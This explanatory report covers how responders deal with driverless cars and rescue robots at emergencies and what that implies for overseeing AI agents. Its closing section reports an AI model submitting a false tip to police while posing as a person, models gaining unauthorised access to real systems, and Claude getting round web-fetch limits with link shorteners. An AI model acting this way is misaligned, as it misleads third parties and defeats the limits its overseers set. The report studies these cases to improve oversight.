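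Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation before going, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The cars got through 7,000 dark lights that day. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said a surge in requests for remote assistance had slowed its replies, including those on its hotline for responders.

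The event that made the cars fail together also tied up the company that responders needed to call about them. According to Futurism, city staff testified that police had to help move Waymos at four or more intersections by calling the company or a tow truck, or by moving the cars themselves. One staff member who called Waymo was on hold for nearly an hour.

Nobody on the street could tell whether a stopped car was waiting for a reply and might set off at any moment, or had lost its connection and would stay until someone moved it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, so both were possible that night. If all wireless communication had failed, the cars could not have received any remote help, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre.

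According to Mission Local (2025), Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it had suspended its service, and its cars were back on the roads the next afternoon. The suspension stopped new rides, but somebody still had to clear the cars already blocking the road. The company later apologised, changed its driving software, gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

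These changes address the right problems, but outsiders cannot judge whether they are enough. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many cars it had for each remote operator or when it would have more capacity. The number of cars per operator is particularly important because it largely determines how long the queue gets when many cars need help at once.

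### Hand signals in Austin

The first emergency call about a mass shooting in central Austin came at 1:58 a.m. on 1 March 2026. The shooting killed four people, including the gunman, and injured 15. About eight minutes after the call, a Waymo stopped across a street in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reports that the car was trying to make a U-turn. It may have been trying to leave, but the ambulance crew could see only that it had stopped and could not know whether it would finish the turn.

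A police officer got in and drove the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Accounts differ on what the ambulance did. The ambulance service's spokesperson said the officer had quickly moved the car so that crews could proceed, Futurism reports. One of the service's commanders later told city councillors that the ambulance had taken another route, according to The Austin Chronicle. Both could be true if the first ambulance turned away and others used the cleared street. City officials said the blockage did not affect patient care.

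A few minutes later, firefighters found four or five Waymos backed up at a junction on the route they had set aside for ambulances. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

Responders normally direct drivers with hand signals, but the signals failed here and it was unclear why. The cars might not have recognised the gestures, or might have recognised them but classified moving as unsafe. An Austin police lieutenant told councillors that driverless cars had struggled with human traffic control since July 2023 and obeyed traffic lights more than officers. If that is right, gesturing more forcefully won't help, and a crew does better to call the company after the first failed attempt.

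The companies should also have kept cars away. City staff expect them to set up a geofence, a boundary on the map that cars must not cross, about 1,000 feet around a major emergency. On 1 March the geofence was late and much smaller. Waymo said it had given officials a confidential account of the event, including planned improvements to its emergency procedures.

Even a slow-moving car can be dangerous at a fire. In Austin in October 2025, a Waymo entered a fire scene and backed over a hose line, and was stuck on it when the hose filled with pressurised water. A firefighter who sees a car reversing slowly might reasonably assume it is getting out of the way, when it has not detected the hose.

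### Phone lines, voice links and orders to leave

California has the most detailed rules on what responders can demand from these companies. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) became law on 27 September 2024. Its emergency provisions, which apply to vehicles with no human operator on board, took effect on 1 July 2026. The California DMV adopted accompanying regulations on 28 April 2026 and summarises them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

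| What the company must do | Time limit | What can still take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer its emergency phone line | 30 seconds | Finding the right car and moving it |
| Connect a responder beside the car to a remote operator by voice | 30 seconds | Agreeing where the car should go |
| Tell its fleet to leave or avoid an area | 2 minutes after receiving the order | The cars actually leaving |
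| Give an agency what it needs to send such orders | 30 business days after the agency asks | Nothing, if the agency asks before an emergency |

The remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, let a responder move it or make it move as the responder directs. This matters more than the 30-second limit, because a quick answer would not clear a street if the operator could not get the car moved. If a vehicle has controls that someone on board can use, the company must also give police and firefighters access to those controls and training in using them.

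According to the law firm Covington (2026), companies must have plans that explain how to deal with their vehicles in an emergency and how to remove them from the road, and must update these plans every year. A plan helps an officer who has read it before the fire, but a crew that meets several companies' cars may have to remember a different procedure for each.

The law also requires the person answering the phone to have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". Nobody could have situational awareness, as researchers use the term, of a large fleet. Experienced pilots struggled to keep track of even ten simulated drones. A company could more realistically give its staff a map for finding any car quickly and have them learn the details from the responder standing next to it.

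Any dispatcher, police officer or first responder can give these instructions, whereas a request to move one of the responders' own robots normally goes through its team leader. Letting more people give instructions saves time when a car is blocking an ambulance, but two of them could easily give conflicting orders. A police officer might want a car to clear the lane while a firefighter wants it to stay still because there is a hose behind it.

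An order to clear an area has the same difficulty. Under the regulations, cars inside the area must leave and no others may enter. The company must pass the order on within two minutes, but the law sets no deadline for the cars to be gone, and a car hemmed in by fire engines can't leave. A car that drives over a hose to get out does more harm than one that waits. Dispatchers can use such an order to clear the surrounding streets, while the crew deals individually with any car already among the hoses.

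California does not yet require companies to send anyone to the scene, a gap Conklin (2026) pointed out in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. Another law, SB 1246, will change that from 1 July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies will have to dispatch local technicians immediately when responders ask for help, and have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they might need at once. If a whole fleet fails, they will also have to tell local authorities where the cars are and what state they are in. In the 2025 blackout, that information would have shown dispatchers which junctions were blocked before ambulances reached them.

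SB 1246 also covers commercial driverless vehicles with no manual controls. Remote staff must be able to move such a vehicle as directed, turn it off, or put it in neutral so that responders can push it. All three depend on a working connection, so a crew could still have trouble moving the vehicle in a blackout that takes down the phone network.

The penalties are better suited to long blockages than to short, urgent ones. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless vehicle obstructs responders for more than 30 minutes. The 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco would probably qualify for a fine, but the several minutes of failed hand signals in Austin would not. Those few minutes could matter far more to someone bleeding from a gunshot wound than the difference between a 30-minute and a 40-minute delay.

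Texas also announced rules in June 2026 that require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In its July letter, NHTSA told developers that emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases" and called them to meetings by the end of the month. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes a proposal in Congress for nationwide standards. Common standards would be especially useful for remote assistance, where Senator Markey's office (2026) found that companies' policies and staff qualifications varied widely.

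It is too early to tell whether California's 2026 rules have shortened delays, and they do little about a car that misreads police and keeps moving. In November 2026, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get round police cars carrying out a traffic break, a manoeuvre to slow or hold back the vehicles behind them. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a video of the incident. Even if the company had answered a call in 30 seconds, the car could already have passed the police, so only software that recognises the manoeuvre would have helped in time.

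### Drones that nobody can identify

Rescue crews may not know who is flying a stray drone over a disaster, or where that person is. California's emergency orders work because a company receives them, but a hobbyist filming a wildfire has no emergency phone line and may not know that a helicopter is approaching.

Aircrews who see an unidentified drone cannot tell where it will go next, whether its pilot has seen them or what it will do if it loses its radio link. They also cannot block its path, as the officer in San Francisco tried to do with a flare. They can control only their own aircraft, so the surest way to prevent a collision is to ground those aircraft or send them away.

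The squads whose drones nearly collided at Hurricane Michael could have compared routes before take-off, but responders can't do that when they don't know who is flying the other drone.

While aircraft are grounded, the fire keeps burning and people keep waiting for rescue. It can be hard to know when to resume flying, because a drone that has disappeared from view may have landed or may be behind the smoke. If the drone broadcast its identity and its pilot's location, police could find the pilot and confirm that the drone had landed, which would be much stronger evidence that flying was safe than ten minutes without a sighting.

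### Why the incident counts do not give a rate

By August 2023, San Francisco had received reports of almost 600 unexpected stops by driverless cars, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year. Austin's public log had 248 incidents of all kinds by spring 2026.

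These figures show that driverless cars repeatedly interfere with emergency responses, but not how likely a car is to cause trouble when it meets an emergency. Calculating that likelihood would also require the number of times cars passed emergency scenes without incident. Fifty interferences would be a rate of 10% in 500 encounters, but 0.1% in 50,000. A commander might close streets to driverless cars at the higher rate and hardly think about them at the lower one.

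The incident counts are also incomplete. San Francisco considered its 600 stops "likely a fraction" of the true number, and neither Cruise nor Waymo disclosed how often its cars had impeded responders. Austin logs only the incidents people report and does not independently verify them.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Mission Local (2023) found that the San Francisco fire department had written most of its reports since May 2023, as the companies expanded. With more cars on the streets, incidents could rise even if each car behaved no worse than before. In June, the department also renamed the reports from "Unusual Occurrence" to "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", which may have encouraged crews to report more of what they saw.

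The blackout offers a rare chance to compare failures with successes. If the 7,000 dark lights were successful crossings and the 1,500 stalls were separate failures, about one crossing in six went wrong. This estimate is very rough because some cars stalled in traffic lanes, and the 1,500 may count some cars more than once, since Axios put Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at only about 1,000. A failure rate at dark traffic lights is also weak evidence of how the cars would behave around fire hoses.

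California now requires companies to report miles travelled and vehicle immobilisations. Those reports should allow a calculation of stops per mile, but most of those miles will be nowhere near an emergency. To get a more useful rate, the companies could compare their cars' logs with fire and ambulance dispatch records and count how often a car came within a block or two of an active scene.

Human drivers also block ambulances and drive over hoses, so a fair comparison would need the same count for them. It should also include how long each blockage lasted. A human driver will usually move when a firefighter bangs on the window, so the same number of blockages could delay crews far less.

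## Which displays and signals make a robot easier to read?

An operator learns what a robot is doing from a screen, while a firefighter or police officer standing next to it has only its lights, sounds and movements to judge by. If the operator is two streets away, neither a better screen nor a flashing light on the robot will help both of them.

### A large map or a large picture

Many displays for rescue robots give most of the screen to either a map or video. In *LASSOing HRI*, Drury, Keyes and Yanco compared one display of each kind by having eight people with search and rescue experience use both to drive a robot around a test arena they could not see. Participants had 25 minutes to find victims and then five minutes to return to a place they had already visited.

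The map-centred display had a 3D map made of blue blocks, with a model of the robot in the middle. Its video window turned with the camera. The video-centred display had a large picture from one camera and a smaller one from another, placed like a car's rear-view mirror. A panel below the main picture turned yellow and then red as the robot approached an obstacle. The map was at the edge of the screen.

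The participants thought aloud, and the researchers judged whether each comment showed good or poor awareness of five things. The table gives the percentage of comments in each group. One comment could count in several rows, and many counted in none.

| Kind of awareness | What it covers | Map-centred display | Video-centred display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the robot is relative to landmarks | 15% good, 18% poor | 14.1% good, 14.1% poor |
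| Activities | How the robot is moving and progressing | 6% good, 3% poor | 15.2% good, 1.1% poor |
| Surroundings | Which obstacles are close | 12% good, 21% poor | 29.3% good, 23.9% poor |
| Status | The robot's health and mode | 2% good, 6% poor | 1.1% good, 9.8% poor |
| Overall mission | Progress towards finding victims | 0% good, 3% poor | 0% good, 3.2% poor |

Drury and colleagues conclude that the map-centred display was better at showing the robot's location and status, and the video-centred display was better at showing its surroundings and activities. Only the difference in activities was statistically significant. That difference makes sense, because an operator can easily see on video whether the ground is moving past.

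The evidence for the map is much weaker. Its advantage in status comes from two good comments against one, and six poor comments against nine. In location, it had slightly more good comments but also more poor ones. Operators often knew where they were because they recognised something they had seen before, which required a clear picture.

The two robots also differed in ways that had little to do with map size. The one with the video-centred display had lights and a rear camera, while the other had a single camera and blue map blocks that sometimes covered the video. The video-centred display might have done less well against a map that didn't cover the video.

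Neither layout prevented mode errors. One participant said "C'mon, I know I can fit through that hole" without realising that safe mode was stopping the robot from going through. When operators knew the robot wasn't touching anything but could not work out why it wouldn't move, safe mode was the most common reason. A short message beside the picture, giving the mode and the obstacle that had triggered the stop, would probably have made the reason clear, which a larger map or picture would not have done.

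### Scores for danger and signs of people

A display can also show the operator an interpretation of the scene. In their mock disaster, Ruan and colleagues added three scores, each from 0 to 1, to a screen that already had a map, a camera picture and radiation readings. One score was for signs of human activity, such as personal belongings, one was for radiation, and one was for interference with the robot's laser sensor. A warning sounded when a score rose.

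The participants were 16 university staff and students, not responders. Each did one five-minute search with the scores and one without. The robot could follow a planned route by itself, and participants could take over at any time. They also had to keep judging whether pairs of 3D shapes were identical or mirror images, to simulate the other demands on a responder's attention.

The researchers analysed data from 14 participants. With the scores, people switched between autonomous and manual control faster when the situation changed (p = 0.040), reported a lower workload (p = 0.007) and trusted their own understanding of the scene more (p = 0.031). The scores did not significantly improve how many victims they found, how well they did on the shapes or how often they completed the route.

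These results are promising but fragile. Ruan and colleagues did not correct for their 12 comparisons because the study was exploratory. None of the three results meets the standard Bonferroni threshold, a p-value below about 0.004. The warning sound, rather than the scores, may also have caused the faster switching, especially as the researchers had advised participants to take manual control when the situation changed.

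The researchers excluded two people, one of whom had "zero trust in any robot system" and never used the autonomous mode. Leaving her out made the comparison cleaner, but some responders may share her distrust, and the results cannot show whether the scores would help them.

Responders seem moderately interested in this kind of information. The 22 responders whom Ruan and colleagues surveyed in eight countries rated its usefulness at an average of 3.6 out of 5 for understanding a situation and 3.9 for helping to predict or limit an unforeseen emergency. On average, they wanted it to be 74.6% accurate to trust it, but only 67.8% accurate to find it useful.

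Those thresholds are hard to apply. In the Florida and Missouri drone exercise, a program could have met both by labeling every building undamaged. One respondent had a more practical standard and would accept any level of accuracy as long as responders knew how reliable the information was.

The survey also asked how responders would like to receive this information. Almost everyone chose vision and sound, but 11 also chose vibration, which only four were using at the time. In the mock disaster, some participants waited for the three-second warning sound to finish before they switched modes, and Ruan and colleagues suggest that a vibrating joystick might work better.

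### Robots that follow firefighters' procedures

The European NIFTi project, which worked with fire services in Germany and Italy, tried to make its robot's behaviour familiar to the people using it. Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues describe the project in *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*. Firefighters exploring an accident move between places with a useful view, such as beside a car window. The project's software worked out similar places for the robot, so if an operator told the robot to "go to the car", it would drive to one of them instead of the middle of the car.

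The researchers hoped that operators would understand a robot more easily if it searched the way they would. They also gave it a voice, so that it could describe what it saw and report whether it could carry out an instruction. *Establishing Human Situation Awareness Using a Multi-Modal Operator Control Unit*, by Larochelle, Kruijff and colleagues, describes a display meant to show the robot's plan at all times, so that operators would not have to wonder why it was doing something. The fire services had more basic requests, including a screen they could use in gloves, read in sunlight or darkness, and learn quickly.

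In January 2011, three firefighters tried the display at a mock tunnel accident in a Dortmund garage. The robot had trouble planning paths through the debris, so they had to drive it themselves. Technical problems cut two of the 15-minute runs short. The firefighters found five, eight and 11 of the 15 cars, dummies and other objects.

The firefighters also sketched maps as they went, and placed most of the objects within about a metre of their true positions. Larochelle and colleagues take this as a sign of a fairly good mental map. But the firefighters found only four of a possible 15 dummies across the three runs, partly because the robot's cameras were 50 centimetres above the floor and gave a poor view into the cars. An operator can therefore know the layout well and still miss most of the casualties, so a sketch map is a poor test of what the operator has overlooked.

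In joint exercises that July, understanding a robot's situation also depended heavily on what people told each other. The safety directors stood within sight of the robots and knew the most about their surroundings, but the rules let them describe those surroundings only to prevent damage to a robot. In difficult missions without strict communication rules, the radio became overloaded, people received orders from several colleagues at once, and the team had a poor shared understanding of the situation. Letting the safety director answer one specific question, such as what was holding the robot, might have helped without adding much radio traffic.

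The most ambitious trial took place that December in a real tunnel in Italy, with wrecked vehicles, debris and smoke. This time the robot could navigate by itself and talk to its operator, although a hidden person did the speech recognition. All the operators began by sending the robot to chosen points, but took back control about five metres in, where the route became harder and there was more to look at.

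Kruijff and colleagues suspect the operators did not trust the robot because it too often failed or stopped without adequately explaining why. They acknowledge that its autonomous navigation was also slow and sometimes failed. If the robot was simply bad at crossing debris, the operators were right to take over, and a better explanation would not have changed that.

The trials did not include a robot that ignored firefighters' procedures, so they cannot show whether copying the procedures made this robot easier to understand. They do suggest that copying the procedures is not enough, because a robot that stops beside the right car window still confuses an operator who can't tell whether it has finished looking or has failed to get any closer.

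### Lights, gestures and speech

People near a robot need signals they can understand without a screen. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) tested two sets of signals on a wheeled robot. One used only the coloured lights on the robot's base, and the other used a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which could gesture, turn its head and speak.

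The study used five messages. For the idle message, the base showed a green light or the humanoid sat still. The table shows the other four, with the percentage of correct answers across both parts of the study.

| Message | Light signal | Humanoid's signal | Correct with lights | Correct with humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants attention | Flashing white | Waves and asks for assistance | 39% | 85% |
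| About to turn left | Yellow light moving along the base | Looks and points left, and announces the turn | 33% | 77% |
| Error | Pulsing red | Shakes its head, crosses its arms and reports an error | 77% | 91% |
| Path blocked | Pulsing red | Points at the obstacle and asks someone to clear it | 77% | 54% |

Schreiter and colleagues call a signal legible if people interpret it correctly, and intuitive if they find it easy to understand without instruction. A signal that is intuitive but not legible can be more dangerous than a puzzling one, because a firefighter who wrongly thinks its meaning is obvious may step into the robot's path instead of staying back.

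In the online part of the study, 97 people watched short videos, which they could replay. At a museum in Munich, 139 visitors watched the real robot in groups. The average legibility score fell from 0.65 online to 0.35 in the museum, where 1 means every answer was correct. Scores fell more for the lights than for the humanoid's signals. Ratings of how easy the signals were to understand fell only from 3.33 to 2.95 out of 5. The two scales are not directly comparable, but this suggests that many visitors misread signals without finding them especially difficult.

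The average scores are hard to reconcile with the results for individual messages. The humanoid's signals scored 0.55 overall, but the four results in the table would give an average of about 0.61 even if nobody had recognised the idle message. The drop in the museum was large, but this mismatch makes its exact size uncertain.

The answers people could choose from also limit what the results mean. For the turn, the correct answer was only that the robot had announced a turn, so the study did not test whether people knew which way it would go, which someone sharing a narrow corridor with it would need to know. For the blocked path, the correct answer was "error", and no option mentioned an obstacle. People who understood the spoken request might have answered that the robot wanted attention and been marked wrong. The red light could also have led people to the correct answer without their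 knowing that anything was in the way.

### Would the signals work at a fire?

Noise could reverse the advantage of the humanoid's signals. When the researchers removed the speech from the blocked-path message, only 28% of people read it as an error, compared with 77% for the red light. They tested only one message this way, but the result is the study's best indication of what might happen beside a running fire engine. A breathing mask and hood would make speech even harder to hear.

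A bright light would probably be easier to see through smoke than a pointing arm. But a flashing red or white light is easy to confuse with the lights of emergency vehicles, so responders might not connect it with the robot.

The museum visitors also had far fewer distractions than a firefighter would. They were there to watch the robot, the researchers had screened off the area, and a sound marked the beginning and end of each message. A firefighter dragging a hose might glance at the robot for only a second and miss the key part of the signal.

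Training, however, should make the signals easier to read. The visitors had to guess what each signal meant, but a crew could learn a few light codes in minutes, even if the codes were not intuitive. Large disasters bring in crews from many agencies, and some will not have had the training, so all the agencies would have to use the same codes.

Schreiter and colleagues recommend using lights to show a robot's status and a combination of signals to show its intent. That is sensible for a museum or a warehouse, but at a fire it may be better for the operator to announce a turn by radio, because the firefighter can hear the message without seeing the robot.

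The most urgent question in the stairwell example was whether the robot was about to move, and none of the five messages would have settled it. The idle signal could mean either that the robot had no task or that it was planning its next one. A more useful light would come on only when the motors were locked, to show that the robot could not move until its operator released it.

### Observability, predictability and directability

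*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) proposes three requirements for robots that work closely with people. Its examples come from DARPA's 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which teams remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot through disaster tasks, such as picking up a hose and attaching it to a tap.

- **Observability** means that people can see the relevant parts of the robot's status and of what it knows about the task and surroundings. The operator placed a virtual hose over the real one on the screen. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose moved away from the real one and made the error visible.
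- **Predictability** means that people can anticipate the robot's actions well enough to plan their own. Before the robot moved its arm, a virtual arm showed where it would end up. It was green if the robot could reach that position and red if it could not.
- **Directability** means that people can influence what the robot does. The operator could drag the virtual hose back into place, which corrected the robot's estimate as well as the picture.

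Each requirement also applies in reverse, since a robot may need to know what people are doing. For example, Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues (2026) are building a simulator to study how robots could infer an operator's intent during a search (*Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming*).

Johnson's team learned why a robot needs to be observable, predictable and directable when they tried to automate picking up the hose. Their first script played a recorded sequence of movements without pausing. The robot could not check whether it had grasped the hose, and the operator had no chance to check either. The next version paused after each step and showed the operator the next one. This made the robot observable and predictable, but an operator who saw a bad movement coming could only abort and record a new script. The final version made the robot directable by also letting the operator change,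 repeat or skip a step.

In the competition, the team used about 50 scripts over five hose runs, and half the scripts needed some intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered each time.

The team came first with 52 of a possible 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39. This is encouraging, but it is not a test of the three requirements, because the teams also differed in software, skill and practice. The winners were also expert users of their own system. *Coactive Design* still influences robot design, but *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis that draws on it, also describes a system for expert operators. A firefighter who uses a robot twice a year might not cope with a screen full of virtual arms and editable scripts.

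The requirements also help identify what went wrong between a robot and people who have no screen. In Austin, the ambulance crew could observe the stopped Waymo but not predict its next move, and responders at the nearby junction could not direct the cars with hand signals, so a brighter roof light would not have fixed either problem.

An agency buying a robot needs a detailed list of requirements. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into 21 groups. The groups separate the information a robot provides from the means of controlling it and from a person's ultimate authority to override it. Of the 448 requirements in a second collection, 412 also fit these groups. Such a list could help an agency notice that a specification covers status readings but omits restarting after a failure.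 The list cannot show whether operators will understand the readings. A robot could display its mode as required and still confuse its operator when the robot reaches a gap.

### Can a supervisor have too much information?

The main objection to these additions is that a supervisor's attention is limited. Johnson and colleagues warn designers that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Responders surveyed by Ruan and colleagues named information overload and fragmented information among the causes of their fatigue. In the Subterranean Challenge, repeated gas reports from one robot added to the workload of the winning team's supervisor.

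Some experiments suggest that extra information need not increase workload. In the mock disaster, participants reported a lower workload with the three scores on the screen. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, studied a system that steers ships away from collisions. The amount of insight people had into the system's reasoning affected their situation awareness and performance but not their mental workload.

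The objection is still serious for someone supervising several robots, whose warnings could all arrive together. Neither result covers that situation, which is the one that worries critics most. The participants in the mock disaster had one robot, and the researchers had told them that the three scores would never appear at the same time, so overload was unlikely. People supervising ships also usually have more time to read an explanation than someone supervising a robot on an unstable floor.

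How information reaches the supervisor probably matters more than how much there is. A robot's planned route can stay on the map until the supervisor wants to look at it, while an alarm interrupts their work. Designers can therefore keep a lot of information available but interrupt the supervisor for only a few things. Examples include CoSTAR's Copilot, which put the supervisor's tasks in order, and robots that request help only when they need it.

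*A framework for semantics-based situational awareness during mobile robot deployments* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) combines several indicators into one score for how much is going on around a robot. A high score means the scene may need the operator's attention. An operator with six robots could use the scores to decide quickly which one to look at first.

A single number would also not show the reason for the warning. Radiation and a dropped rucksack could both raise the score, but a supervisor might want to pull the robot back from radiation and send it closer to a rucksack. Adding one word for the main cause would take up very little screen space and save the supervisor from opening another window to find it.

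## What do these findings imply for the oversight of autonomous agents?

An autonomous agent is software that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal someone has given it. Some agents direct robots, while others only read web pages, fill in forms or send messages. The problems people have had with robots at disaster scenes suggest six requirements for overseeing agents. For most of these requirements, there is better evidence that the problem exists than that the proposed remedy works.

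| Requirement | Finding behind it | Support for the problem | Support for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the mode and the time of last contact | Operators forgot that safe mode was on, and a supervisor did not realise that a robot out of contact was stuck | Moderate: several cases, few people | Weak: nobody compared displays with and without this information |
| Confirm effects by an independent source | Video of a valve could not show whether gas was flowing | Moderate: similar gaps in several missions | Weak: one clear success |
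| Make silent failures announce themselves | Unnoticed recording and camera faults accounted for all four lost missions at Hurricane Ian | Moderate: one response, and one bug caused three of the losses | Weak: nobody tested an alarm |
| Budget the supervisor's attention | Supervisors missed finds, and pilots lost track of drones as fleets grew | Strong: competitions and a simulator agree | Moderate for smaller fleets, weak for scheduling software |
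| Name who may stop an agent | Accounts of robot teams do not state who may order a stop | Weak: a gap in procedures, not a count of accidents | Weak: inference only |
| Give outsiders a way to reach its operator | Driverless cars ignored hand signals until responders called the company | Strong that it happens, but no rate | Moderate: calls worked in Austin but met long queues in a blackout |

An agent's display should show how old each reading is, because a robot's position from four minutes ago looks the same on a map as one from the last second. It should also show the agent's mode beside the reading, in plain words such as "stops for obstacles" instead of "safe".

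A second source is useful only if it would give a different reading if the action had failed. The flowmeter at the German chemical plant met that condition, but another camera pointed at the valve would not have.

Software can warn of a missing result if it has a rule for what should be there. The drone that was not recording at Hurricane Ian could have alerted its pilot after a minute without new images, since a mapping flight should produce them steadily. When the software cannot detect a fault, the people due to receive the results have to notice that something is wrong. If a data manager expects a map by four o'clock and none arrives, someone should call the crew.

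Every alarm takes some of the supervisor's time, so an agency should work out beforehand how much time is available. If each of six robots needs 45 seconds of attention every five minutes, they occupy one person for 90% of the time. Six robots would be within the limit from a fan-out calculation, but they would leave the supervisor only 30 seconds in every five minutes for anything unexpected. Four would leave two minutes.

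Naming who may stop an agent has the weakest support of the six measures, but it costs almost nothing, so an agency has little reason to wait for better evidence. Giving outsiders a phone number costs more because someone has to answer it and be able to act on what the caller reports.

### Six robots and a lost link

Suppose an earthquake has damaged several apartment blocks. A supervisor sets the search priorities, and an AI agent assigns areas to four drones and two ground robots. At 14:05 a radio relay fails, and the supervisor loses contact with one drone and one ground robot, both in area C. At 14:07 the incident commander wants area C cleared because a helicopter is coming to lift out a casualty.

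| Person | What they see | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | A map on which area C is "not clear: two robots out of contact" | Whether to call in the helicopter, hold it or move the casualty another way |
| Supervisor | The missing drone's position at 14:05, its 12 minutes of remaining battery and its instruction to fly home if the link fails | How each robot leaves, and when to report the area clear |
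| Firefighter in area C | A ground robot standing on a staircase, and perhaps a drone overhead | Whether to keep away from the robot or call for a stop |
| Helicopter pilot | Nothing from the robots' displays | Whether it is safe to approach, based on the commander's report |

The commander decides that the area must be clear, but the supervisor is better placed to decide how, because the commander can't see each robot's battery level or route. The agent also needs to receive the order, because otherwise its software could detect that nobody is searching area C any more and send another drone to finish the search.

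Ordering everything to stop at once can be dangerous, because a drone in flight could stop in several ways. If its motors cut out, it falls on whoever is below. If it hovers, it stays in the helicopter's way and runs down its battery. If it lands where it is, it may come down on loose rubble or next to the casualty. The supervisor should instead tell any drone in contact to leave on the side away from the helicopter's approach, at a set height, and land at the launch point.

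The missing drone will not receive any of these orders. It should be flying home, as instructed before take-off, but the supervisor cannot confirm this from the screen, so someone at the launch point has to see it land. If nobody does, the battery reading gives a rough limit, since a drone with 12 minutes of charge at 14:05 should not be flying much after 14:17. The commander needs the time of last contact to work out this limit and decide whether to hold the helicopter for at least ten minutes or have a crew carry the casualty out.

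The ground robot is probably standing still, but it might resume its old task when the relay comes back. Its software should wait for a new instruction after a long loss of contact. Until the supervisor can confirm that it will, firefighters should stay off the stairs below the robot. The robot may not have to leave, because indoors it is not in a helicopter's way. If the commander wanted the area cleared because a wall was about to fall, people would have to get out, but the robots could stay. The supervisor can work out who and what has to leave only if the commander gives the reason for the order.

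Shutting down the agent might not clear the area either. The robots might continue their last tasks, wait or return to base, depending on their settings, and the supervisor would suddenly have to direct all of them by hand. Anyone with the authority to shut down the agent needs to know which of these the robots will do.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

A software agent that controls no robots can act much faster than a drone, has no body for anyone to notice, and may affect people who do not know it exists. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI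 Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the model had posed as a person.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after it was sent. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

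The need for independent confirmation also applies to this case. The police could use their own records to establish what had happened to the tip, without relying on the model's account or Anthropic's. A company that tests agents on other people's websites could routinely ask the owners for such records.

Mode errors can also occur with autonomous agents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports an earlier case in which a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Treating a live connection as a closed test resembles driving a robot at a wall while believing that safe mode is on.

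Silent failures are harder to catch in software agents. At Hurricane Ian, missing images were a sign that something had gone wrong. In Philadelphia, a check for unfinished work would have found no fault, because the model had completed a task that it should not have attempted. A more useful check would hold certain kinds of action, such as submitting a form to the police, until a person approves them.

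A phone line for outsiders would not have helped the Philadelphia police, because they had no reason to think that software had sent the tip. A firefighter in front of a driverless taxi can see the car and usually the company's name, and an aircrew that meets a stray drone at least knows the drone is there. Messages from a software agent should therefore state that software sent them and name someone to contact.

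Stopping a software agent is usually safer than stopping a drone, which may fall, although the interruption could leave a payment or a file transfer half finished. The difficulty is stopping the agent in time, because it can send a form in moments and a supervisor who noticed a minute later could not take it back. Limits on what the agent can reach therefore have to be in place before it starts. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic later cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

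Such limits are less dependable if the agent tries to get round them. Anthropic described most of the behaviour it disclosed that October as "persistence", in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude reached data that required a token or a fee, and others in which it used link shorteners to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. An attempt to get past a restriction should therefore alert the supervisor even if it fails.

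Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, and what happened to the tip supports that. The case is better evidence of slow detection than of harm. The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it took to inform the police. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, but shortening the second requires a rule about whom to tell and how soon.

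### The EU's oversight duty and Microsoft's draft code

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. A drone may need several minutes to return to its launch point and land before it is in a safe state, so a button that cuts the motors would be a poor way to comply.

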